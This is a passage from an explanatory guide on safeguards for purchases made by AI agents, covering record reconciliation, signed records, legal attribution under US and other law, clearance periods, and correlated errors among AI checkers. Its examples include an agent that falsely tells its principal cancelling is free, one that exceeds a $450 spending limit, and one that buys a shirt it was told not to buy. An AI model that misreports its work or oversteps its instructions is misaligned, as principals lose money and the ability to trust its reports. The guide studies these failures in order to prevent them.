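| Poor bargain | No | The $340 van isn't in the record |

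Better design can make mismatched terms visible by requiring a specific hour or asking for one. A poor bargain is harder to spot because every line on the screen is correct. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study made the same point about web searches, saying they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly.

Ben's software could list the other vans his agent considered, with their prices. That would reveal a cheaper van the agent had passed over, but not one in a listing it never opened. To find the $340 van, Ben would have to do his own search or send a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's results. The unnoticed price gap in Project Deal suggests that even full information about prices might not be enough.

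## Comparing the records after the deal

Even if Ben reads every line before he confirms, the payment system may charge him twice the next day, or his agent may later give him the wrong cancellation fee. *Reconciliation* can reveal such errors. It means comparing the separate records that people and companies keep of the same deal to find where they differ.

### How reconciliation works

For the van, the procedure has five steps:

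1. Collect both sides' copies of the signed record, what each agent told its principal, the record of the payment, and proof of delivery, such as a form that Ana and Ben sign when he picks up the van.
2. Match these records by a common identifier, such as a deal number that appears on all of them.
3. List any record that should exist but doesn't.
4. Compare the rest field by field in ordinary code.
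5. Send any difference to both principals, with the conflicting entries and the source of each.

The identifier shouldn't depend on the terms. If the software looked for Ben's payment by searching for $420, it would miss a charge of $480, which he would want to know about. The hash of the signed record isn't enough to identify the deal either, because it changes whenever the agents change a term. The deal number should stay the same throughout, and the hash shows which version each side has.

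The agents' reports are the hardest records to compare because ordinary code can't detect that "you can cancel any time at no charge" conflicts with a cancellation fee entered as 210.00. The simplest solution is for Ben's agent to report to him by filling in the same form as the signed record. Ben needs to see the completed form, because the agent could fill it in correctly and still tell him something else in conversation.

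A language model could read the agent's messages instead, but it might miss the conflict. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of how well language models reconcile accounting documents, reports a detection rate of only 60% for invoices whose subtotal, tax and total don't add up.

### Four records of one hire

Suppose three of the failures happen in the same hire. Ana's agent sends a signed offer, and Ben's agent signs it too, but the message with Ben's signature never reaches Ana. Ben's agent pays through a link in the offer, and the payment system charges his card twice. Ben's agent then tells him the van is booked and cancelling is free. On Wednesday, two days before the hire, software compares four records.

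| Field | Ben's copy of the signed record | Ana's copy | Report from Ben's agent | Card issuer's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal number | 1187 | 1187 | 1187 | 1187 |
| Status | Signed by both | Signed by Ana only | Booked | Paid |
| Total price | $420 | $420 | $420 | $840, in two charges |
| Cancellation before collection | $210 | $210 | Free | No entry |

The status row shows the missing acceptance. Ana's software has only an unaccepted offer, so it may let someone else hire the van. The price row shows the double charge, since both charges have deal number 1187. Without that number, they could be for two different hires. The last row shows the false report.

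The code can show that two records differ, but not always which one is right. Counting how many records agree doesn't show this either, because several may have copied the same mistake. A person has to look at the difference, and what Ana or Ben can then claim depends partly on the law.

### When one side has no record

Ana at least had half a record. If her software had also lost the offer, or if Ben's agent had invented the booking, she would have no record. A program that only looks for conflicting entries would then report no problem, because it would have nothing to compare with Ben's copy.

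Each side therefore has to send a list of all its open deals with the other, and the code has to go through both lists. If deal 1187 is on Ben's list but not on Ana's, his software sends his copy again and requests a search for that number, since the message may just have been late. If Ana's software finds nothing, or doesn't respond by a set time, both principals get a warning and Ben's software stops any further payment.

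Until Ana replies, Ben should assume that he has no van, but he should call her before he books another, or he could end up with two. The software must not copy his record into her calendar, because she may already have promised the van to someone else that weekend, and his record shows only what his side believes.

### When all the records agree and are wrong

Suppose Ben's agent forgets the dog before the agents fill in the form. Both copies of the signed record then list no dogs. The agent reports a van for one person and no dogs, the card issuer records a single charge of $420, and the collection form matches the signed record. The code finds no difference, even though Ben has brought his dog to the van.

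These records all agree because they come from the same mistake. The comparison needs at least one record from before the mistake, such as Ben's own instructions, saved when he typed them. Comparing them with the other records still wouldn't reveal a wish he never mentioned or the cheaper van, because neither appears in any of the records.

People can also alter records to make them match. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) describes a company where managers approved requests to buy goods, and staff later raised the amounts on the approved requests to match the orders. Anyone who compared only the final documents would have found that they matched. If the company had kept a hash of each request as the managers approved it, checking the final request against that hash would have revealed the change.

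### Linking records from different companies

So far, every record has had the number 1187. In practice, three companies may hold Ben's instructions, Ana's booking and the card payment, each under its own number.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record includes the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task in which the user ruled out a purchase.

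The retailer had no reason to refuse the order. The user may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and that access still worked. The agent provider had never shared the instruction not to buy.

Aashis Luitel, who wrote the article, proposes giving each task a random reference that every company involved stores with its own records. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), another printing of the article, explains that the reference gives the agent no authority by itself. The agent provider has to sign a record that connects the reference to the user's account, the particular agent and the limits the user approved. The retailer checks that record at checkout, so it can refuse to sell the shirt. The retailer then saves the reference, the rule it applied and its decision, and the payment service saves the same reference.

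A deal number would come too late in the shirt example, because the dispute is about whether the agent should have made a deal at all. Ben's reference should therefore start when he gives his agent the errand. The signed record can then include both his reference and Ana's, linking the deal to what each of them originally asked for.

Reid and colleagues call this kind of gap a *broken attribution chain*. They propose that each organisation sign a log of what its agents did, and that a shared identity system connect every agent to a principal whom the other side can check. An investigator can then join the logs into one history. Without the identity system, that history could lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. Any later change to a log must also be detectable, for example because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. As with the signed record, a signature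 shows only who vouched for an entry, not that the entry is true.

These proposals depend on companies adopting the same system, which nobody yet requires. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally make certain agents keep records of their actions as they happen, but wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. AP2's signed receipts cover part of the chain, although Stuff points out that AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence. The US standards agency NIST is working on identity and permissions for agents, but plans to cover agents inside organisations first and those from untrusted outside sources later.

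Sellers have their own reason to want linked records. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that some consumers may blame an agent to get out of purchases they regret. It advises retailers to ask their payment providers what evidence of authorisation to keep.

### The credit-derivatives backlog

In the early 2000s, banks made credit derivative deals faster than they compared the records. A credit derivative is a contract that transfers the risk that a borrower won't repay a bond or loan. Traders agreed these contracts privately, and office staff compared the two firms' records afterwards. The industry calls this step confirmation, but it is a form of reconciliation, because the traders had already made the deal.

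According to *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, large firms made an average of 644 credit derivative trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 a week in 2005. By the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made that month. Of these, 63% were over 30 days old and 41% over 90 days old.

One cause of the delays was that firms confirmed trades by fax. A dealer typed up the terms and faxed them to the other firm, where someone compared them with that firm's record by hand, signed them and faxed them back. The other main cause was that hedge funds often transferred their side of a contract to a new firm without telling the original dealer. These transfers made up 13% of trades but 40% of the confirmations that were more than 30 days late. Dealers usually discovered them when a payment arrived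 from the wrong firm, which could take 90 days or more because payments were quarterly.

Of nine dealers that GAO reviewed, five generally checked the main terms of all their credit-derivative trades informally before they sent out the full paperwork. Two did this only for riskier trades, and the other two generally didn't, because their customers preferred not to.

No dealer could easily stop the transfers alone, since its customers could move to a competitor that still allowed them. In September 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the 14 dealers and their regulators together. The dealers agreed to targets for clearing the backlog and took several steps:

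- Staff from two firms sat in one room and compared their trades until they had settled all or nearly all of them.
- Firms moved to electronic matching, which handled 46% of trades in September 2005 and 85% in October 2006.
- Customers agreed to get the original dealer's consent before transferring a contract, and the major dealers promised to answer such requests within two hours.

By the end of October 2006, the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days had fallen by 94%, from 97,650 to 5,558. The improvement was harder to maintain as trading grew. An industry survey reported in *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* found that the average backlog rose from 5.5 days of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007.

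The known losses were small. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more through an error connected with the backlog, and they considered those losses immaterial. But the market was calm, and few of the companies whose debts the contracts covered had defaulted. A major default could have forced firms to settle thousands of contracts while they still disagreed about the terms or who owed the money.

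Agents could create a similar backlog much faster if people still compare the records by hand. A company should therefore automate the comparison before it lets its agents make more deals than its staff can check. It should also check the other party's identity in each deal, because a correct price doesn't show that the contract is with the right firm.

### Matching orders, receipts and invoices

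Companies that buy goods have a routine version of reconciliation called the *three-way match*. Before they pay, they compare the order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) expresses the match as three rules:

- quantity on the invoice ≤ quantity ordered
- price on the invoice ≤ price ordered
- quantity on the invoice ≤ quantity delivered

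Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $12 each, 95 arrive, and the supplier bills for 100. The invoice passes the first two rules and fails the third, so the company doesn't pay $60 for chairs it never got. A four-way match adds a rule that the invoice can't cover more goods than the buyer accepted after inspection. If three of the 95 chairs are broken, a bill for 95 passes the three-way match but fails the four-way one.

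These rules protect only the buyer. If the supplier delivers 95 chairs but bills for 90, the invoice passes, and the supplier loses $60. When two principals compare records to benefit both of them, the code should report a difference in either direction.

The documents often disagree. Inside Supply Management's *The Monthly Metric* (2019) reports that even the most efficient companies once got all three documents to match on the first attempt only about 30% of the time. Better technology has helped, but in a 2015 survey cited there, nearly a third of organisations still had a first-time match rate below 70%.

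More recent figures vary with what people count. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) gives an average exception rate of 18.4%, but an exception can be any invoice that needs a person's attention. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) reports that 3.8% of 251,734 records in a multinational company's purchasing log broke a rule on matching amounts or on timing, for example because the company paid before the goods arrived. This narrower figure is the more reliable measure of mismatches because it comes from actual transactions, but it covers one company, and a stricter rule would have produced a higher rate.

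These figures can't be used to predict how often agents' records will differ, because a van hire involves no pallets that could be miscounted, and a signed record removes some of the typing errors that affect invoices. But even established companies with standard forms find enough differences to justify using code to check every deal.

### When to compare

A difference is most useful to Ben while he can still act on it.

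| When | What the code compares | What Ana and Ben can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after signing | Both copies of the record and the agents' reports | Resend the lost acceptance and correct the cancellation fee |
| Before each payment | The amount and deal number with the signed record and earlier payments | Stop the second charge |
| At collection | The collection form with the signed record | Correct a mistake before Ben drives away |
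| A month later | The card statement with the signed record | Ask for a refund |

Like Ben's spending cap, a check before payment has to run where the payment happens, so the card issuer or processor needs to know that deal 1187 allows only one payment of $420.

Auburn University RFID Lab's *Project Zipper*, a study of deliveries from clothing and other brands to retailers that ran from 2017 to 2018, used both kinds of timing. Eight brands scanned goods by barcode and by a radio tag on each item. Two brands held any box whose scans differed, and a worker repacked it until the scans matched. The other six noted the difference but didn't reopen the box, so the retailer could still receive the wrong goods.

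Using barcode data alone, researchers at the Auburn University RFID Lab found that nearly 70% of orders had an error somewhere between packing and receipt. For brands that used RFID tags to reconcile shipments, they found an error in only one order. The tags also gave better data, so timing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The lab cautions that its sample doesn't represent the whole industry, and suppliers of the equipment supported the research.

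Some comparisons can't happen before Ben pays. If he pays on Tuesday and collects the van on Friday, there is no proof of delivery when he pays. A hire platform could hold his money until both of them sign the collection form, but Ana would then have to wait until Friday to be paid.

### What reconciliation costs

Comparing a few fields takes very little computing, but people have to deal with the differences. Many of these will be harmless, such as a card payment that is two cents off after a currency conversion or a return time that two systems store in different time zones.

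Automation can increase the number of alarms. *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance* (Scheer, 2026) gives a typical exception rate of 8% for invoices without automation and 12–18% with it, though the figures are only a rough guide. Some of the extra alarms are useful, because software catches mismatches that people overlooked. But software also applies rules strictly, so it flags invoices that a person would have accepted as close enough.

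Suppose a company compares the records of 1,000 deals a month, and the code flags the ten that contain a real error along with 110 that don't. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, someone spends more than nine hours a month on them and may start to dismiss the real errors too.

Allowing small differences reduces the work. A tolerance of 1% on price would let Ana's charge differ by up to $4.20, while the number of dogs should match exactly. But a seller who knew the tolerance could add just under 1% to every bill, so a company should also compare the total it paid each supplier with the total it agreed to pay.

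Incomplete records also cause false alarms. In one Project Zipper order, the brand's tag readers counted 1,156 items and the retailer's counted only 419. The Auburn University RFID Lab thinks this was mainly because some boxes never passed a reader. Software that treated every unread tag as a missing item would have reported 737 missing.

The common identifier also creates a privacy risk. If Ben's software used the same reference for the van, a campsite and a vet, those businesses could combine their records and learn a lot about him. Stuff recommends references that are short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. Ben's software can create a new reference for each errand, but the companies still have to keep it with their records long enough for him to dispute a charge.

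Comparing records means showing some of them to the other side. Auburn University (2020), reporting on a trial of shared supply-chain records, says confidentiality is most companies' main concern. Ben's instructions include his $450 ceiling, so his software should privately compare the instructions and his agent's report with the signed record, and send Ana only the fields that concern her. She may need to know that someone gave Ben the wrong cancellation fee, but not what else he and his agent discussed.

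## When a deal binds in law and how it can be undone

Comparing the records can show Ben that his agent agreed to pay $480 when his limit was $450. Whether he legally has to pay depends partly on where he and Ana live. They trade in dollars, so this section starts with US law.

### Why a deal Ben never saw may bind him

When one person negotiates for another, the deal binds the principal if the negotiator had authority to make it. *Actual authority* is what the principal has given, in words or by implication. *Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Suppose Ben had sent his brother to hire the van and told Ana that his brother would handle everything. If the brother agreed to pay $480, the deal would probably bind Ben, because Ana had good reason to believe he could agree to that price and didn't know about the $450 limit.

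Agency law probably doesn't apply directly to software. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense under common law, which courts develop through their decisions. Some scholars disagree and would treat them as "constructive agents". Kolt suggests that the two views might be compatible if the case for applying agency law grows stronger as an AI agent becomes more autonomous.

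Ben can still be bound by the deal even though his agent isn't legally an agent. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. The Act is a model text that states can enact as law. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

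Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same wording. The Act's official comments explain that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters were mostly thinking of simple programs, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts automatically. But in 1999 they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents that act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

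Section 9 attributes a signature to the person whose act it was, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. So Ben can't argue that his agent accepted the $480 and he didn't. If Ana's agent hires out the van after she has withdrawn it, the signature is still hers, and Ben may have a claim against her when there is no van on Friday.

The Act leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It doesn't settle what "until Monday" means, or whether a contract exists if Ana and Ben understood those words differently.

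Section 15 does help with a lost acceptance. A message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no person knows it is there. Ana has therefore received Ben's acceptance if it reached her booking system, even if her agent overlooked it. An automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived, but not that its content arrived unchanged, so Ana's acknowledgement should include the hash of the record she received.

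Other countries have similar laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract between automated systems isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step.

### When an individual can escape an error

Section 10 of the uniform act has three rules for a change or error in a record that one side sends to the other.

- **Agreed checks.** If both sides agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors and only one side used it, that side can avoid a wrong record if the other side's check would have caught the problem.
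- **An individual's own error.** Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid its effect if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- **Everything else.** The law of mistake applies, along with any contract between the parties.

To use the rule on individual error, a person must promptly report the mistake and say they didn't intend to be bound. They must also return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other side asks, and must not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

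Suppose Ben books directly with Ana's agent, types 11 June instead of 4 June, and gets an immediate booking. He can probably get out of it if he tells Ana at once. But if her agent had first shown him the details and he had tapped yes without reading them, the rule would no longer help him, because he would have had a chance to correct the date.

The rule seems to be little use when both sides have agents. The comments class a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error" and exclude it, so Ben can't use the rule if his agent enters "Dogs: 0". If Ben mistypes the date while instructing his own agent, the error is an individual's, but he didn't make it while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". A court might read the section more generously, but Ben shouldn't rely on that.

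The rule on agreed checks is more promising, because the Act's definition of a security procedure includes encryption and acknowledgements. Ana and Ben could agree beforehand to both verify the hash. If the price then changes from $420 to $480 on its way to Ana, and only Ben's software checks the hash, he can avoid the $480 record.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) likens a verifiable chain of authority between principal and agent to an agreed security procedure. Such a chain would help prove whose agent signed, but not that the terms are right, so the parties should also agree on how to check the terms.

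Ben's only remaining legal argument about the dog is mistake, which is stronger if Ana had reason to know about the error. His agent may have mentioned the dog to Ana's agent an hour before it signed "Dogs: 0", but a court would still have to decide whether Ana had reason to know something that only her agent had read.

### Proposals that are not yet law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended that December that countries consider it. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

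Article 5 of UNCITRAL's model law (2025) resembles section 14 of the US act. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

Countries can add an exception, Article 8. It prevents the other side from relying on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If Ben's agent agreed to pay $4,200 for the weekend, both conditions would probably hold, because Ana would see that something had gone wrong. At $480 she has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the exception wouldn't help him.

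The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, has gone further in protecting consumers with its model rules on "digital assistants", adopted in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to the institute's summary in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if those actions deviate from reasonable expectations. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic.

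At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University asked whether this is fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. If Ben doesn't have to honour his agent's strange purchase, the seller may lose money without having done anything wrong. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission cautioned that some provisions may go too far and discourage innovation. The institute's project page, *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, limits the work to contracts between businesses and consumers. The rules would therefore protect Ben if Ana were a hire company, but not if she were renting out her own van privately.

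In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. Fortune reports that the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that acts for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. It would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent and for keeping auditable records. It had not become law when the article appeared in late August. The provisions Fortune describes would give Ben better evidence, but they don't specify who bears a loss.

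| Text | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Law in 49 US states and the District of Columbia | Parties who have agreed to deal electronically |
| Section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act | Law | Parties whose automated systems make contracts |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Proposal for countries to enact | Parties who use automated systems to make or perform contracts |
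| European Law Institute's model rules | Proposal | Consumers and businesses |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill in the US Senate | Users and certain agents that act for them |

### Who bears the loss on a payment

Even if a deal doesn't bind Ben, the money may already have left his account. An article on Mondaq, which publishes work by law firms, outlines the US rules on payments by agents.

| How the principal paid | Main rule | What happens if the agent exceeded its instructions |
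|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The payment probably counts as authorised, but the consumer can dispute a purchase they didn't accept or that wasn't delivered as agreed |
| Business payment order or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

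If Ben stops trusting his agent, he should tell his bank as well as the agent's provider. Once the bank knows he has withdrawn the agent's permission, it has a weaker case for holding him responsible for later payments.

A credit card protects him best when the seller doesn't deliver. If he pays for a van that Ana has withdrawn, he can dispute the charge because he never got it. If his agent accepts $480 and Ana hands over exactly the van described in the record, he has much weaker grounds for a dispute because she has delivered what the agents agreed on.

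The position between Ben and his agent's provider is less certain. These payment rules don't settle it, so courts have to look at each case. Mondaq's example is an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The ticket meets every preference the traveller selected, but the traveller could argue that they obviously needed a connection they could catch. Asking travellers to approve the conditions before every purchase would reduce such disputes but make the service less attractive.

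A separate article on Mondaq calls these purchases "misauthorized". Nobody stole Ben's card, and he gave the agent some authority, but he didn't want this result. As with the shirt that an agent ordered against instructions, each company involved may have accurate records of only part of what happened.

Visa now requires companies that let agents pay to verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. A company that follows these rules may avoid Visa's penalties, but its customers can still claim that it broke its contract with them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Ben would be unwise to rely on this argument, because it is one official's opinion.

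### Stopping, cancelling or disputing a deal

Ben can stop a bad deal more easily before it takes effect than he can dispute it afterwards. A *clearance period* is a delay before a deal takes effect, during which a principal may stop it. After that period ends, Ben needs a right to cancel, which can come from the deal's terms or from the law and may cost money. Under the van record, for example, he can cancel before collection if he pays $210.

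Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, EU countries had until 19 December 2025 to change their laws to let consumers do this by pressing a button. But the right applies only to purchases from traders, and it has exceptions, including car rental for specific dates. Ben should make sure the terms give him a right to cancel, rather than assume the law does.

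A dispute procedure is for problems that stopping or cancelling can't resolve. The terms should specify who decides, how long each side has to complain and what happens to the money in the meantime. A hire platform can decide under its own rules. If Ana and Ben have no platform, they may end up in a small claims court.

Ben can also dispute a charge with his card issuer. If the issuer upholds the dispute, it credits his account, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Payment processors may penalize or drop merchants with too many disputes, so a small seller may be harmed even when buyers dispute purchases they simply regret.

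### What happens when a principal doesn't answer

A deal that needs confirmation lapses if a principal stays silent, while a deal with a clearance period goes through. Article 6 of the European Law Institute's model rules allows either approach. It requires a supplier to use a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

Suppose a company's agents make 100 deals a month, and five of those deals contain a serious mistake. The manager is busy and opens only 60% of the notices, but she decides correctly on every one she opens.

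| | Silence ends the deal | Silence completes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Good deals lost | 38 of 95 | None |
| Bad deals that go through | None | 2 of 5 |

Completion on silence is better for this company if a bad deal costs less than 19 times as much as losing a good one, because 38 ÷ 2 = 19. If a share *p* of all deals is bad, the threshold is:

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If only one deal in 100 is bad, the threshold rises to 99.

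Each default encourages managers to make a different mistake. If good deals keep lapsing, the manager has a reason to approve everything without reading it. If deals go through without her approval, she can easily ignore the notices, and the share she opens may fall well below 60%.

American commercial law gave silence a legal effect long before AI agents existed. A contract to sell goods for $500 or more is usually enforceable only against someone who has signed a written record of it. Section 2-201(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code makes an exception when one merchant sends another a written confirmation within a reasonable time, and the recipient has reason to know its contents but doesn't object in writing within ten days. The recipient then can't use its missing signature as a defence, though the sender must still prove that the two made a deal.

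A supplier's agent might email a furniture shop to confirm an order for 100 chairs at $12 each that the shop's agent never placed. If the email sits unread for ten days, the shop may have to argue about whether a deal existed. A short objection within that time would have kept its simpler defence. The shop's software should match every incoming confirmation to an order and alert a person if it can't find one. The rule doesn't apply to the van, because Ben is hiring it, not buying it.

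Companies can also write their own rules on silence. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers four versions of a clause for cases where an agent does something unexpected. The draft is for contracts between businesses, and the European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

| Version | What the company must do | If it stays silent |
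|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The action doesn't bind it |
| B | Object promptly, then get the other side to agree | The action binds it |
| C | Promptly reject or accept the action | The draft doesn't specify a result |
| D | Reject the action promptly | The action binds it |

A company that chooses version C should state what happens if nobody responds. It should also replace "promptly" with a number of hours, or the two sides may argue about whether a notice sent the next morning was prompt enough.

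### The van with a 24-hour clearance period

Suppose the agents sign the record at 18:00 on Tuesday 1 June. Under its terms, the hire takes effect at 18:00 on Wednesday unless Ana or Ben stops it first. Until then, either can stop it for free, without the $210 cancellation charge. Ben's $420 and Ana's weekend remain reserved, and no payment goes out. Both get the terms on a trusted surface, with the deadline and a button to stop the hire.

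The 24 hours should start only when each side's software has acknowledged the same hash. Otherwise, Ben's software might count down to a hire that Ana's software has no record of. The record should also name the system that must receive an objection, so that Ana and Ben can't disagree about whether he pressed the button in time.

| Failure | Can Ben still stop it on Wednesday? |
|---|---|
| Mismatched terms | Yes, if the software compares the two return times or he calls Ana to ask |
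| Lost instruction | Yes, if he notices "Dogs: 0" |
| Exceeded authority | Yes, if he notices that the total is $480 |
| False report | Yes, if his agent has already made the false claim and he checks it against the record |
| Missing agreement | There is no hire to stop, but he has time to resend the acceptance or find another van |
| Poor bargain | Yes, if he finds the $340 van |
| Faulty execution | No, because the double charge comes after the period ends |
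| Unauthorised counterparty | No, unless he finds out that Ana has withdrawn the van, but Ana can stop it |

The extra day is particularly useful for avoiding a poor bargain, because Ben can search for other vans himself on Tuesday evening without the risk of losing Ana's.

Ben's freedom to back out can cost Ana money, because she has to turn away other customers while she holds the dates for him. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he backs out and a 50% chance that she then can't find anyone else before Friday. Compared with a hire that Ben can't back out of, the clearance period costs her an average of 0.20 × 0.50 × $420 = $42. If they had made the deal two months ahead, the chance that she couldn't find another customer might be only 10%, and the average cost would fall to $8.40.

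She could charge a small fee for holding the dates, shorten the period to a few hours, or keep a waiting list of customers who want the van if Ben drops out. She can also stop the hire herself, but if she is too busy to read the notice and doesn't respond, the hire goes through even though the van has bad brakes.

A fixed 24-hour clearance period doesn't suit a late booking. If the agents agree at 18:00 on Thursday, the period ends at 18:00 on Friday, two hours after Ben is due to collect the van. When the period would end after collection, the software should skip it and ask both people to confirm the hire on Thursday evening instead.

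## Choosing safeguards for a given deal

A clearance period can't help if Ben books the van the evening before his trip, and each of the other four safeguards also doesn't cover every case. If Ana and Ben applied all five to every deal, a $12 book would take as much trouble as an $18,000 order.

### Which safeguard catches which failure

In this table, "catches" means the safeguard exposes the failure in time to prevent the harm, even if neither principal is paying attention. "Limits the loss" means the failure still happens but does less harm. The ratings assume sensible versions of all five safeguards, in which code checks the limits when the agent commits to a deal, the form asks for exact dates and hours, and the software compares the terms with each principal's own saved words.

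| Failure | Limits | Signed record | Confirmation | Reconciliation | Clearance period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched terms | Misses | Catches | Catches if people read carefully | Limits the loss | Catches if people read carefully |
| Lost instruction | Misses | Misses | Catches if people read carefully | Limits the loss | Catches if people read carefully |
| Exceeded authority | Catches | Misses | Catches if people read carefully | Limits the loss | Catches if people read carefully |
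| False report | Misses | Catches if people read carefully | Catches if people read carefully | Catches | Catches if people read carefully |
| Missing agreement | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Limits the loss |
| Poor bargain | Limits the loss | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if people read carefully |
| Faulty execution | Limits the loss | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Unauthorised counterparty | Limits the loss | Misses | Catches if people read carefully | Limits the loss | Catches if people read carefully |

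Some of these ratings depend on details. A spending cap reduces a double charge only if the card issuer enforces it, and confirmation would reveal a missing agreement if a hire platform logged both answers. To guard against a poor bargain, careful reading has to include searching other listings during the clearance period. Reconciliation happens after signing, so if the terms are wrong, it can only help Ana and Ben find out sooner.

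Limits, a signed record and reconciliation together catch five of the eight failures, and ordinary code can run nearly all of these checks. Once set up, they cost very little per deal, so they make sense for deals of any size. The other three failures, a lost instruction, a poor bargain and an unauthorised counterparty, go unnoticed unless a person checks the deal. Confirmation has no plain "catches" in its column, so its value depends entirely on how well people read what they are confirming.

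### When a second check adds something

Suppose Ben misses 40% of lost instructions when he reads his screen, and a second check misses 30%. The share that gets past both is:

share Ben misses × share of those that the second check also misses

If the two checks fail independently, they both miss 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%. But if Ben overlooks everything that the second check overlooks, the second check misses 75% of what Ben misses. They then both miss 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, the same as the second check alone.

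The combined rate can stay near 30% if both checks rely on the same wrong record. If the screen and the second check both take Ben's instructions from his agent's memory, and the dog is missing from that memory, neither has an instruction to compare with "Dogs: 0". Using the same reader twice has a similar effect. If Ben overlooks a line when he confirms on Tuesday, he will probably overlook it again when he sees the same screen in a clearance period on Wednesday. Ana is a different reader, but she can't catch this error because she doesn't know about the dog.

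Ben could have another AI system check his agent's work, but a second copy of the same model is a weak check. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question several times, its random errors were unrelated, but every attempt shared the model's typical error on that question. Asking again can therefore correct a random slip, but not a mistake the model tends to make.

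A different model helps less than one might expect. The same study compared 15 small models and found that their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, on measures that extreme answers don't distort. (At 0, errors are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall together exactly.) Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, and that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. So choosing another company's model may help a little, but using more accurate models for both checks could make their errors more alike.

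*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of AI judges loses in this way. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers to 1,000 such questions with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

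The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found a *φ* of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to 1.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

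For the checks that miss 40% and 30%, a correlation of *φ* gives a combined miss rate of:

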